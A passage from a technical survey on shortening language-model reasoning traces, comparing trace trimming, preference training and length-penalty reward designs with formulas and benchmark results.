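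The model that finds the answers has to be accurate, though. Using the untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points. Even the larger model, which had the answer key, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.9 points. A trace cut just after a correct answer should still end correctly, so the larger model probably sometimes marked a matching number that appeared before the reasoning model had finished deriving the answer. Step 6 would remove most of these examples. The small gains on AIME 2024 may come from traces that had reached the answer but hit the 16,000-token limit before finishing.

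### Keeping one recheck

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, ran an early test of trimming on QwQ-32B-Preview. They sampled ten traces for each training problem, discarded those that ended wrong, and trimmed the rest in three ways:

- They kept only the text up to the first correct solution.
- They also kept the next solution that reached the right answer, which amounts to one recheck.
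- They kept the first correct solution, plus later ones that used a new method.

For each problem, they used the shortest result of each kind. They then applied *preference training*, in which a model sees two traces for the same problem and learns to make one more likely relative to the other. The trimmed trace was the preferred one, $y^+$, and the longest of the ten samples was the rejected one, $y^-$. Their method, SimPO, minimises

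$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^-) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the trace under the model, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred trace should win. Dividing by length means that the loss compares the average log probability per token, so a short trace gets no automatic advantage.

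| Training | Solutions per preferred trace | Tokens per preferred trace | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.0 | 2,408 |
| Fine-tuning on the shortest trace, untrimmed | 2.5 | 1,051 | 93.2 | 2,360 |
| SimPO, shortest trace, untrimmed | 2.5 | 1,051 | 92.4 | 1,872 |
| SimPO, first correct solution | 1.1 | 681 | 91.0 | 1,016 |
| SimPO, first correct solution and one recheck | 1.9 | 879 | 92.8 | 1,331 |
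| SimPO, first correct solution and new methods | 1.6 | 857 | 91.8 | 1,286 |

Keeping only the first correct solution cut tokens by 58 percent and lowered accuracy by 2 points, or ten problems out of 500. Keeping one recheck as well cut tokens by 45 percent and lowered accuracy by one problem. The difference of nine problems could be chance, but there is good reason to expect it. The examples with no recheck contained 1.1 solutions on average, so about 91 percent of their answers were followed by a stop. A student model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would learn to stop after 91 percent of its wrong answers too, and would lose the chance to correct them.

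Chen and colleagues tried only the version with one recheck on other benchmarks. It saved 46 percent of the tokens on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points, and 35 percent on GPQA, where accuracy fell by 0.5. On AIME 2024, it saved 46 percent, and accuracy fell from 46.7 to 43.3 percent, which is one problem out of 30. (The paper's summary gives a saving of 48.6 percent for MATH-500, but its results table gives that figure for ASDIV, a set of primary-school problems.)

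The two traces in each pair usually came from one of the shortest samples and the longest one, so they differed in more than their rechecks. The model therefore probably learned to be brief in general. On AIME 2024, tokens per solution fell by roughly 17 percent, and stopping earlier alone wouldn't explain that.

### Fine-tuning and preference pairs compared

Chen and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on trimmed traces, so their results can't separate the effect of trimming from that of SimPO. Deng and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They cut traces at the first answer, kept only those that were correct after the cut, and used them to train copies of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. One copy had ordinary fine-tuning. Another had a form of preference training called RPO, with the trimmed trace as the preferred response and the untrimmed version as the rejected one.

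| Training | Tokens (% of original) | Average accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on trimmed traces | 74.8 | 79.5 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.8 |
| Preference pairs | 49.4 | 77.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 42.9 |

Fine-tuning cut token use by a quarter without visibly lowering scores on the two hardest benchmarks. Training on preference pairs cut it by twice as much but lowered both scores by more than 5 points. With a tighter limit of 8,000 tokens, both trained models scored higher on average than the original, but perhaps only because more of their traces finished within the limit. A generous limit therefore allows a fairer comparison between a trimmed model and its predecessor.

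After fine-tuning on trimmed traces, the model wrote fewer reflective words on MATH-500 because its traces were shorter, but the rate of self-questioning didn't fall. It wrote a reflective word about every 104 tokens, compared with every 108 before fine-tuning. After training on preference pairs, it wrote one every 147 tokens.

*ChainPrune* (2026) offers an explanation for why accuracy falls when the preferred trace is the short one. Methods like SimPO depend on the difference between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected traces, which tend to rise or fall together. Suppose the preferred trace's average log probability per token falls from −0.5 to −0.7, and the rejected one's falls from −0.5 to −1.2. The gap has grown by 0.5, so the loss improves, but the model has become less likely to write either trace, including the good reasoning in the preferred one. To prevent this, RPO adds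 a term that rewards raising the preferred trace's probability. But RPO still lowered accuracy on the hard benchmarks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Preference pairs can also isolate the rechecks more precisely. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) picks a point in a trace and keeps everything before it fixed. The preferred continuation is the shortest new one that passes verification, and the rejected one is the model's original. In one example, the model has to find the weekday of 14 July 2030, given that 3 July is a Wednesday. By the chosen point, it has derived Sunday by arithmetic and confirmed it twice, first by listing the days and then with modular arithmetic. Training on this pair teaches the model to finish there without affecting how it solves the problem.

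Deng and colleagues also trimmed traces during reinforcement learning. A small model finds the first answer in each sampled trace and cuts there, the model in training writes a new ending, and GRPO trains on both versions. Combined with a reward for short traces, this reduced token use by 48 percent and lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. Preference pairs saved about as many tokens but lowered accuracy much more. The length reward alone reduced token use by 43 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. When they also penalised traces with unusually few reflective words and stopped rewarding short wrong answers, accuracy was 80.7 percent with 36 percent fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning may have worked better than preference pairs partly because its traces always came from the current model, while the offline pairs came from the model before training.

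### When more rechecks made better students

The experiment by Kang and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They took traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets from each source model by cutting every trace at its first candidate answer, at its second, and so on up to its sixth. They then removed problems until every set had 28 million tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each.

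With the Qwen3-8B traces, using six candidates instead of one gave the 4.05-point advantage mentioned earlier, nearly all of it from better first answers. With the R1 traces, the gap was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from rechecks.

Surprisingly, training on examples with more rechecking improves the answer a model gives before it rechecks anything. Kang and colleagues suggest that the rechecks show the student several ways to solve the same problem. Their experiment with traces that contain a correction fits this explanation, because varying the share of these traces changed each student's accuracy by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. Developers who trim examples therefore have no obvious reason to seek out such traces.

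The experiment's training sets probably contained few hard problems, because few traces state the right answer more than six times and models tend to repeat themselves more on easy problems. The set cut at the first candidate answer had 6,754 problems with about 4,100 tokens each, while the set cut at the sixth had 3,405 with about 8,200 each, so the longer traces produced better models despite covering half as many problems. But a developer who trims an existing set keeps the same problems and ends up with fewer tokens, which the experiment doesn't test. Models trained on the trimmed traces would probably have done no better with half the training text.

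Other evidence on what to remove is mixed:

- *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that students did better when they trained on the beginning and end of each trace than on all of it. Removing only the end gave a loss or a marginal gain. The cuts didn't depend on where the answer appeared, so some probably removed needed work.
- *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shortened traces to a fixed number of steps and varied how many of the deleted steps were reflective. This made no significant difference to the students' accuracy, which suggests that rechecks are not especially harmful or especially useful as training material.
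- *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) reports that students reached about 63 percent when the researchers removed all the verification steps, which was an improvement. They reached only about 31 percent when the researchers removed just the connecting phrases inside those steps. If this result holds more widely, developers should remove whole rechecks and not just words like "wait".

The results may conflict mainly because the models differed in what they could already do. QwQ-32B-Preview and the distilled R1 model had already learned to reason through training on long traces or reinforcement learning. Trimming changed when they stopped and left most of their ability intact. The models in the experiment by Kang and colleagues were ordinary chat models, with accuracies of 7.9 and 35.3 percent before fine-tuning. They had to learn how to solve the problems from the same traces, so a second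 derivation of the answer gave them more to learn from.

### Trimming traces that lost the right answer

Chen et al. and Kang et al. discarded traces with wrong final answers before trimming the rest. This removed every trace in which the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. They would have discarded the invented trace about multiples of 4 because it ends on 9, even though its first half is a correct solution.

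If developers trim responses before filtering them, they can keep one that reaches the correct answer, 10, and then changes it to 9. Cutting the response after "The answer is 10" makes it a correct example. Developers can also use it to build a preference pair that teaches the model not to abandon a correct answer, in which the preferred continuation gives 10 as the final answer and the rejected one goes on to 9. Deng and colleagues seem to have filtered after the cut, so their training data may include such pairs, but they don't report how many.

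Their reinforcement learning method treats these traces similarly. Suppose the original trace abandons the right answer and has an advantage of −1, and its trimmed version has +1. The derivation of 10 appears in both, so its average advantage is 0, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it −1. The rechecking that led the model to abandon 10 gets −1, and the new ending gets +1.

These traces may be scarce. At the 3.4 percent rate that Zhou and colleagues measured on MATH-500, 10,000 traces would give about 340, a large share of them from the same few problems. In some, the model would have reached the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, and training on those would reward a bad solution. Requiring the forced answer to stay correct at two consecutive points before the model loses it would remove some of these flawed cases.

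### Choosing whether to trim

Trimming makes the most sense when a model already reasons well, its rechecking rose sharply when it was trained on example traces, and most of the extra rechecks come after correct answers. On current evidence, the safest version is to fine-tune the model on its own trimmed traces and leave one recheck in many of them. Training on preference pairs saves more tokens, but developers who use this method should test the model on hard problems before and after training.

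For a model that can't yet reason at length, trimming the traces probably hurts more than it helps. Preventing a model like the small distilled ones from ever abandoning a correct answer would add only about 3 points, whereas the models trained on the shortest traces in Kang and colleagues' experiment ended up 4 points behind. A reasonable compromise would be to train on full traces first and then briefly on trimmed ones. Deng and colleagues roughly followed this sequence, because DeepSeek had already trained the distilled model they used on R1's traces, but no one seems to have compared the two orders directly.

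Trimming is unlikely to help much if the model's checks are unreliable, because the remaining rechecks will probably overturn right answers as often as before.

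## Penalties for length

Developers can change the reward so that long traces score lower than short ones. Published penalties often shorten traces by a third to two thirds, and the milder ones reduce accuracy only slightly. But most penalize tokens equally before and after the answer, so they can remove reasoning the model needs along with useless rechecks. None of the main studies measured whether the model abandoned fewer correct answers after this training.

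### What each formula compares a trace with

Four designs from early 2025 are the basis for most later ones. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compare each trace with the shortest and longest traces in its group. If trace $i$ has $\ell_i$ tokens, then

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

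A correct trace gets an extra reward of $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest trace to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong trace gets $\lambda_i$ only if $\lambda_i$ is negative, so it gets no bonus for being short. The developers multiply this extra reward by a weight and add it to the ordinary reward.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare a correct trace only with the other correct traces for the same problem. Its reward is

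$$r_i = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct traces' lengths, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong traces get 0, and because $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct trace scores higher than a wrong one.

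Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, compare the trace with a length $n$ that the prompt asks for, as in "Think for 2000 tokens". Their first reward is

$$r_i = \text{correct}_i - \alpha\,|n - \ell_i|$$

where $\text{correct}_i$ is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. This penalises traces that are too short as well as those that are too long. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens and the model has the answer after 800, stopping there costs 0.66 of the reward, so this version encourages rambling. Their second reward treats $n$ as a maximum:

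$$r_i = \text{correct}_i \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - \ell_i) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct trace now gets more reward if it is shorter, and its reward falls gradually if it exceeds the length limit.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts off each response at a fixed token limit, then gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This method needs no coefficient, but it applies the same limit to every problem.

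### The same penalty for rambling and for necessary work

The table applies the Kimi formula, with an illustrative weight of 0.2, to a group of four traces. Trace B reached the right answer after 800 tokens but continued unnecessarily to 3,000, while trace C needed all 3,000 to reach it. Trace D also reached the right answer after 800 tokens but later abandoned it.

| Trace | Tokens | First correct answer | Final answer | Length reward | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with no length reward |
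|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | Right | +0.5 | 1.1 | +0.85 | +0.58 |
| B | 3,000 | 800 | Right | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| C | 3,000 | 3,000 | Right | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| D | 3,000 | 800 | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

B and C get the same penalty, although B could have stopped after 800 tokens and C couldn't. This is the central weakness of penalties on the whole trace, and the other designs have it too. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, Arora and Zanette's formula gives B and C a reward of 0.87 each, and a token limit either accepts both or rejects both. The length reward also barely changes the advantage of the trace that abandoned its answer.

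In practice, the damage is smaller than the example suggests, because a model that trains on many such groups can learn which text is safe to drop. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Hong, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of each trace came after the first correct answer in several published models. The table shows the results for versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, with the paper's own method in the last row.

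| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | Share after answer (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens | Share after answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 3,549 | 55.2 | 28.5 | 8,681 | 28.6 |
| 4,000-token limit (Hou and colleagues) | 83.7 | 2,101 | 39.8 | 28.6 | 6,431 | 21.0 |
| Comparison with correct traces (Arora and Zanette) | 82.8 | 1,543 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 7,049 | 17.4 |
| Separate penalties (Hong and colleagues) | 83.8 | 1,505 | 7.9 | 34.0 | 6,077 | 10.9 |

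Multiplying the averages shows roughly where the savings came from. On MATH-500, the original model wrote about 1,590 tokens up to the first correct answer and 1,960 after it. The model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty wrote about 1,320 and 220, which is 17 percent less text before the answer and 89 percent less after it. This makes sense because a model can drop the text after a right answer and still get the reward for correctness. On AIME 2024, the same penalty saved only 19 percent of all tokens, compared with 57 percent on MATH-500.

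### Results from early 2025

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 models for only 100 reinforcement learning steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, its AIME 2024 traces shrank from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 percent. The penalty adapted to difficulty to some extent. Compared with reinforcement learning without a penalty, the 0.2 setting reduced token use by 77 percent on grade-school problems and 22 percent on AIME.

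Hou and colleagues lowered their limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. At each stage, they picked the checkpoint with the shortest traces among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on older AIME problems. The table shows each model before training and after the last stage.

| Model | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
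|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 5,560 → 1,938 | 82.9 → 83.2 | 15,484 → 5,631 | 29.4 → 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 3,084 → 1,881 | 88.5 → 86.9 | 9,463 → 5,301 | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 4,289 → 2,162 | 95.1 → 93.8 | 13,822 → 7,631 | 78.8 → 72.5 |

The distilled model lost the least, probably because it had never had reinforcement learning, so the same training that shortened its traces could also teach it to solve more problems. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B had already had that training. (The paper's introduction puts their average loss at 2 percent, but its results table gives 2.5 and 3.2 points.)

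The limit made the distilled model stop sooner and also changed how it reasoned. Per 1,000 tokens, the model used far fewer phrases of hesitation and self-correction, slightly fewer phrases of verification, and slightly more phrases used in calculation. By contrast, fine-tuning on trimmed traces left the rate of reflective words about the same.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR to follow a requested length, and it missed that length by about 3 percent on average on mathematics problems. Its accuracy was about 1 percent below that of a copy trained with the same 4,000-token window but no length target. A version trained with a maximum length instead of an exact target closed that gap. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver adopted both rewards for its own model, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps after the main reinforcement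 learning and then the maximum-length reward for about 100.

### Separate penalties before and after the answer

Hong and colleagues avoid the central weakness by treating the text on either side of the first correct answer differently. They score a trace as follows:

1. If the final answer is wrong, give a reward of 0.
2. Otherwise, find the earliest sentence that contains the correct answer and split the trace there.
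3. In the first part, compare the meaning of neighbouring, overlapping groups of sentences. The average similarity, $I$, measures repetition before the answer.
4. Divide the length of the second part by the length of the whole trace. This ratio, $E$, measures continuation after the answer.
5. Give the reward

$$r = g(I)\,(1 - E)$$

The function $g$ stays close to 1 while $I$ is below 0.5, drops to a half at $I = 0.7$, and is about 0.12 at $I = 0.8$. It allows some repetition because solutions written by people also contain some.

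If we ignore $g$, trace C in the group of four keeps its full reward, because nothing comes after its answer. Trace B gets 0.27, because 2,200 of its 3,000 tokens come after the answer. The formula now penalizes rambling but not necessary work. But GRPO still applies one advantage to the whole trace, and B's would be about −0.68. Training would therefore make the 800 tokens in which B solved the problem less likely, along with the rambling, even though B solved it faster than either of the other traces that ended correctly.

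The researchers then tested the two penalties one after the other on DeepScaleR.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 1,437 | 87.7 | 2,593 | 41.1 | 7,561 |
| Penalty after the answer | 87.2 | 959 | 87.6 | 1,970 | 41.0 | 6,681 |
| Then penalty before the answer | 85.4 | 345 | 83.5 | 1,247 | 34.7 | 4,810 |

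Penalising text after the answer saved 12 to 33 percent of the tokens and had almost no effect on accuracy. The second stage, which penalised repetition before the answer, saved more tokens but reduced accuracy on AIME by 6.3 points. This is good evidence that text after the answer is safer to cut, though the second stage also lowered the token limit from 16,000 to 8,000, which may account for some of the loss on AIME.

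A text search for the answer can match a number that appears in the trace for another reason. Hong and colleagues trained only on problems whose answers were numbers with at least two digits, which avoids many of these accidental matches. But a trace for the multiples-of-4 problem might open with "I need the multiples of 4 between 10 and 50". That sentence contains the correct answer, 10, so the search would count nearly all the real work as unnecessary.

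### How length penalties fail

Accuracy on hard problems usually falls first, and an average over several benchmarks can hide the drop. Under the token limit, QwQ-32B lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 but 6.3 on the harder AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues also found a threshold below which further shortening sharply reduced this model's accuracy. Developers should therefore plot accuracy against length for each benchmark during training and keep a checkpoint from before the drop.

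*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) traces part of this loss to the common reward of $1 - \gamma\ell_i$ for correct traces and 0 for wrong ones. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.0001 and only one trace in a group of four is right, with 3,000 tokens. Its reward is 0.7, which is 0.525 above the group's mean. Without the penalty, it would have been 0.75 above. The group has no shorter solution to imitate, yet the penalty has removed 30 percent of the encouragement for solving the problem. If all four traces were right and equally long, the penalty would cancel out, so here it weakens the rare success and leaves the easy one alone. (Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the lone trace's advantage, but it creates another problem, described below.)

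The Kimi formula has a different problem when every answer in a group is wrong. Such a group would otherwise have no effect on training, but the length reward gives the longest trace −0.5 and the shortest 0, so the model learns to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve.

A model may also start skipping steps it needs. Hong and colleagues suspect that this is why accuracy fell when they penalised repetition before the answer. Developers can check for this by counting the tokens up to the first correct answer, both before and after training. If that count and accuracy both fall, and the count falls steeply, the penalty is making the model skip necessary steps. It is less worrying if only the text after the answer gets shorter.

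In the worst case, the model stops reasoning. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a model that writes queries for a recommendation system, a task that needs very little reasoning. The developers compared GRPO with and without a length penalty that applied whether or not the query was good.

| Stage | Query quality (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5 | 52 |
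| Quality reward only, end of training | 73.2 | 62 |
| With length penalty, early in training | 72.8 | 6 |
| With length penalty, end of training | 64.8 | 0 |

Early on, the penalty seemed to work extremely well. By the end of training, only 0.2 percent of replies contained any explicit reasoning, and quality was lower than before training. The share of replies with no reasoning is therefore worth tracking from the start. A mathematics model might not collapse this way, because it loses much more reward when it skips the reasoning.

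A badly chosen coefficient can cause any of these failures. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 shortened traces so quickly that the model apparently had no time to adapt, and its accuracy fell more than at lower settings. The first L1 reward can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. If the prompt sets a target of 300 tokens and the model needs 3,700 to solve the problem, the correct trace scores −0.02, while a wrong trace of exactly 300 tokens scores 0.

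GRPO can also cancel the coefficient. Suppose every trace in a group is correct, so that the rewards differ only by length and spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the advantage of the shortest trace is

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. This is as large as the advantage of the only correct trace in an ordinary group of four. On easy problems, a tiny preference for brevity thus becomes as strong as the preference for a right answer. Arora and Zanette found that accuracy dropped sharply when they divided by the standard deviation, so they left that step out. If changing the coefficient makes little difference to how fast traces shrink, this division is the first thing to check.

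### Newer penalties and when to apply them

Many later designs weaken the penalty on hard problems. *PACE* (2026) uses a penalty that rises from 0 for the shortest trace in the group to 1 for the longest, and ties its weight to the share of traces that solve the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only traces that come close to the maximum length $L$. The penalty starts at $L - B$ tokens, where $B$ is the width of a buffer, and for a correct trace its size is

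$$\lambda\, s^{\gamma}\, \frac{\ell_i - (L - B)}{B}$$

where $s$ is the share of traces that solve the problem, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\gamma$ at 2, a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a sixteenth of the full penalty. Wrong traces get a fixed fraction of the penalty, and a trace that reaches the maximum without finishing always gets all of it. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further, shortening traces on easy problems and lengthening them on hard ones.

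Using the success rate to measure difficulty has a drawback when the goal is to reduce abandonment, because a model may fail a problem by repeatedly abandoning the right answer. On the five problems where Zhou and colleagues saw this most often, the model's success rate was at most 37.5 percent, so these methods would treat the problems as hard and allow more reasoning.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a problem's difficulty from the length of the model's own outputs. This has a similar drawback, because an easy problem looks hard if the model writes more than it needs to. A better measure would probably be how often the model's traces reach the right answer, even if they later switch to a wrong one.

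Developers can also adjust the strength of the penalty during training. *APR* (2026) describes a method by Su and Cardie that sets the penalty coefficient from the gap between the model's accuracy and a reference model's. This is a sensible safeguard against too high a coefficient, but accuracy on hard problems may fall while the average stays steady, so developers should measure the gap separately on hard problems.

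Another precaution is to add the penalty late. Du and colleagues trained without a penalty at first, because it could slow early learning, then applied a constant one for the rest of training. After the main training, they also ran a separate phase to shorten traces. Lowering a token limit in stages follows the same logic. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, Hou and colleagues got slightly better accuracy and shorter traces by lowering the limit in stages than by training at 2,000 tokens from the start. For QwQ-32B, lowering it in stages did not improve accuracy.

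Recent model reports describe length penalties as an ordinary part of training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three levels of reasoning effort, each trained by reinforcement learning with a different length penalty and context window. A developer who uses such a model should measure abandonment separately at each level, because each was trained differently.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on different kinds of task. Two of the runs didn't adjust the reward at all. In the run on tasks with constraints, a response could lose reward for its length only if it scored no better than its group's average. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and grew to 0.25 over the next 16,384. Late in the run, the researchers added a small term that compared lengths within the group. They also subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard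 deviation, which keeps the coefficient from cancelling.

This is nearly the reverse of Arora and Zanette's choice to penalise only correct traces. Their choice keeps the model from learning to fail quickly, but adds no length penalty to a trace that rechecks for 40,000 tokens and ends up wrong. The Nemotron penalty would subtract 0.11 from that trace's reward, and the same amount from one that spent all 40,000 tokens looking for a solution. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method called AutoThink that rewards longer wrong traces more than shorter ones, to encourage exploration. That looks risky for a model that abandons correct answers, because it would earn a higher reward by rechecking for longer before abandoning one.

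### Do shorter traces keep more right answers?

A length penalty could reduce abandonment by making rechecks less common. But whether it removes the right ones depends on how well the model checks its work. Suppose each recheck costs $\lambda$ in reward, as it roughly would under the simple penalty on every step that Zhai and colleagues recommend. A recheck then pays off in training only if the probability that the current answer is right is below

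$$\frac{c - \lambda}{c + f}$$

where $c$ and $f$ are again the rates at which rechecks repair wrong answers and overturn right ones. With $c$ at 0.10, $f$ at 0.02 and $\lambda$ at 0.02, the threshold falls from 83 to 67 percent. On problems where 95 percent of answers are right, the penalty strengthens a push to stop that was already justified. On problems where 75 percent are right, a recheck would add 1 point of accuracy but cost the equivalent of 2, so the model learns to skip it and gets more answers wrong.

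A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would avoid this loss. Rechecking a wrong answer would still raise its reward, since the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty of 0.02, and the penalty would discourage only rechecks of right answers. Length penalties therefore work better for a model that checks well but writes too much than for one that checks badly.

The published measurements can't show how much the rate of abandoning correct answers changed. Arora and Zanette measured accuracy and length, as did Aggarwal and Welleck. Hou and colleagues also counted phrases and sorted steps by type. Hong and colleagues came closest because they located the first correct answer, but their penalty and their measure of the text after that answer cover only traces that ended correctly.

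The DeepScaleR experiment suggests that penalizing text after the answer either prevented few cases of the model abandoning a right answer or also removed about as many successful corrections. The penalty reduced that text to 9 percent of the trace, yet accuracy on MATH-500 went from 87.7 to 87.6 percent. If the model had been abandoning right answers in about 3 percent of traces, as similar small models do, and the penalty had prevented most of those cases without removing successful corrections, accuracy should have risen by a couple of points.

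## Rewards and credit tied to the first correct answer

A program given the right answer can find the point where a trace first reaches it. Several newer methods split the trace at that point and assign different credit to the text before and after it. Most of them shorten reasoning by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. Some also learn from traces in which the model abandoned a right answer, so they address the problem more directly than a length penalty does. But their developers mainly report accuracy and length, not how often the trained models abandon right answers.

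### Protecting the reasoning before the answer

In *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that a length penalty on the whole trace discourages useful reasoning and rewards some useless reasoning.

A length penalty harms useful reasoning mainly on easy problems. When every trace in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so every token in the longer traces gets a negative advantage. Longer traces also contain more words like "wait" and "alternatively", so training makes these words less likely, even before the answer, where they may help. According to the analysis, the damage grows with the product $\kappa\sigma_L$, where $\kappa$ is the share of problems on which every trace is correct and $\sigma_L$ is the spread of trace lengths on those problems. This complicates the advice to add easy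 problems to the training mixture, because a length penalty has most of its effect on them.

A length penalty rewards useless reasoning when it occurs in a relatively short trace. If one trace reaches the answer after 800 tokens and stops at 1,200, while the others run to 3,000, its 400 redundant tokens get a positive advantage. Jiang and colleagues state a theorem that a length penalty encourages, on average, the first token after the needed reasoning, but this can't be true in general. A model might always solve a problem in 800 tokens, then stop half the time and write another 400 tokens the other half. Every trace that continues would then be longer than every trace that stops, so the penalty could only discourage continuing. Arora and Zanette's penalty did remove most of the text after the answer on MATH-500, so protecting the text before the answer is the better reason to split the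 trace.

Their method, DECS, works as follows:

1. Split each right trace into pieces at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively".
2. Give a small language model the problem, the known answer and one piece at a time, and ask whether the piece contains the answer. The needed part of the trace runs to the end of the first piece that does.
3. Give each token its own reward. Tokens in the needed part and in the final reply get 1.1. Redundant tokens get $1 + 0.1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the trace. Every token of a wrong trace gets 0.
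4. Compute each token's advantage by comparing its reward with those at the same position in the other traces. A right trace that has already finished counts as 1.1.

Suppose all four traces in a group are correct, and at the 900th token three are still solving the problem while the fourth is rechecking its answer. The rechecking token gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get +0.58. The method is meant to penalize rechecking in this way, but it works less well when some traces are wrong. If two traces are wrong, one correct trace is still solving, and the other is rechecking, the rechecking token gets +0.90 because its reward of about 1 is far above the average.

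A later talk, *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Scheduling* (2026), describes a reward for redundant tokens that falls linearly as the trace gets longer. The researchers trained the small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples that a 72-billion-parameter model had labelled.

DECS also limits the share of easy problems in each batch at first, then raises it as the traces become less redundant. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

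| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | None | 45.2 | 9,340 |
| | GRPO | 49.2 | 6,814 |
| | Lowered token limit (Hou and colleagues) | 45.8 | 3,975 |
| | DECS | 47.8 | 4,000 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | None | 61.6 | 7,857 |
| | GRPO | 63.9 | 6,929 |
| | Lowered token limit (Hou and colleagues) | 62.2 | 4,940 |
| | DECS | 62.5 | 3,968 |

DECS roughly halved the tokens and improved on the untrained models, but ordinary GRPO was about 1.4 points more accurate in both cases, so the shortening still lost some accuracy. Without the limit on easy problems, the smaller model's accuracy was 1.5 points lower, and without the separate token rewards its traces were about 1,100 tokens longer.

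DECS gives a reward of 0 to every token in a trace that abandons a right answer, so it penalizes the derivation of that answer as much as the rechecking that overturned it.

*ADaPT* (2026) and *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduces DEPO, separate needed from unneeded reasoning for similar reasons. *ADaPT* argues that rewarding whole traces for efficiency weakens a model's ability to reason at length. The DEPO paper warns that its results depend critically on the reward model that finds the first correct step.

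### Rewarding earlier exits from the same trace

Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, compare different stopping points in one trace instead of comparing separate traces:

1. Sample one full trace.
2. Cut it at eight random points. At each, tell the model that time is limited, close the reasoning section and make it answer.
3. Go through the answers in order, ending with that of the full trace. The first right answer gets a reward of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers get 0.
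4. Subtract the mean reward to get each version's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

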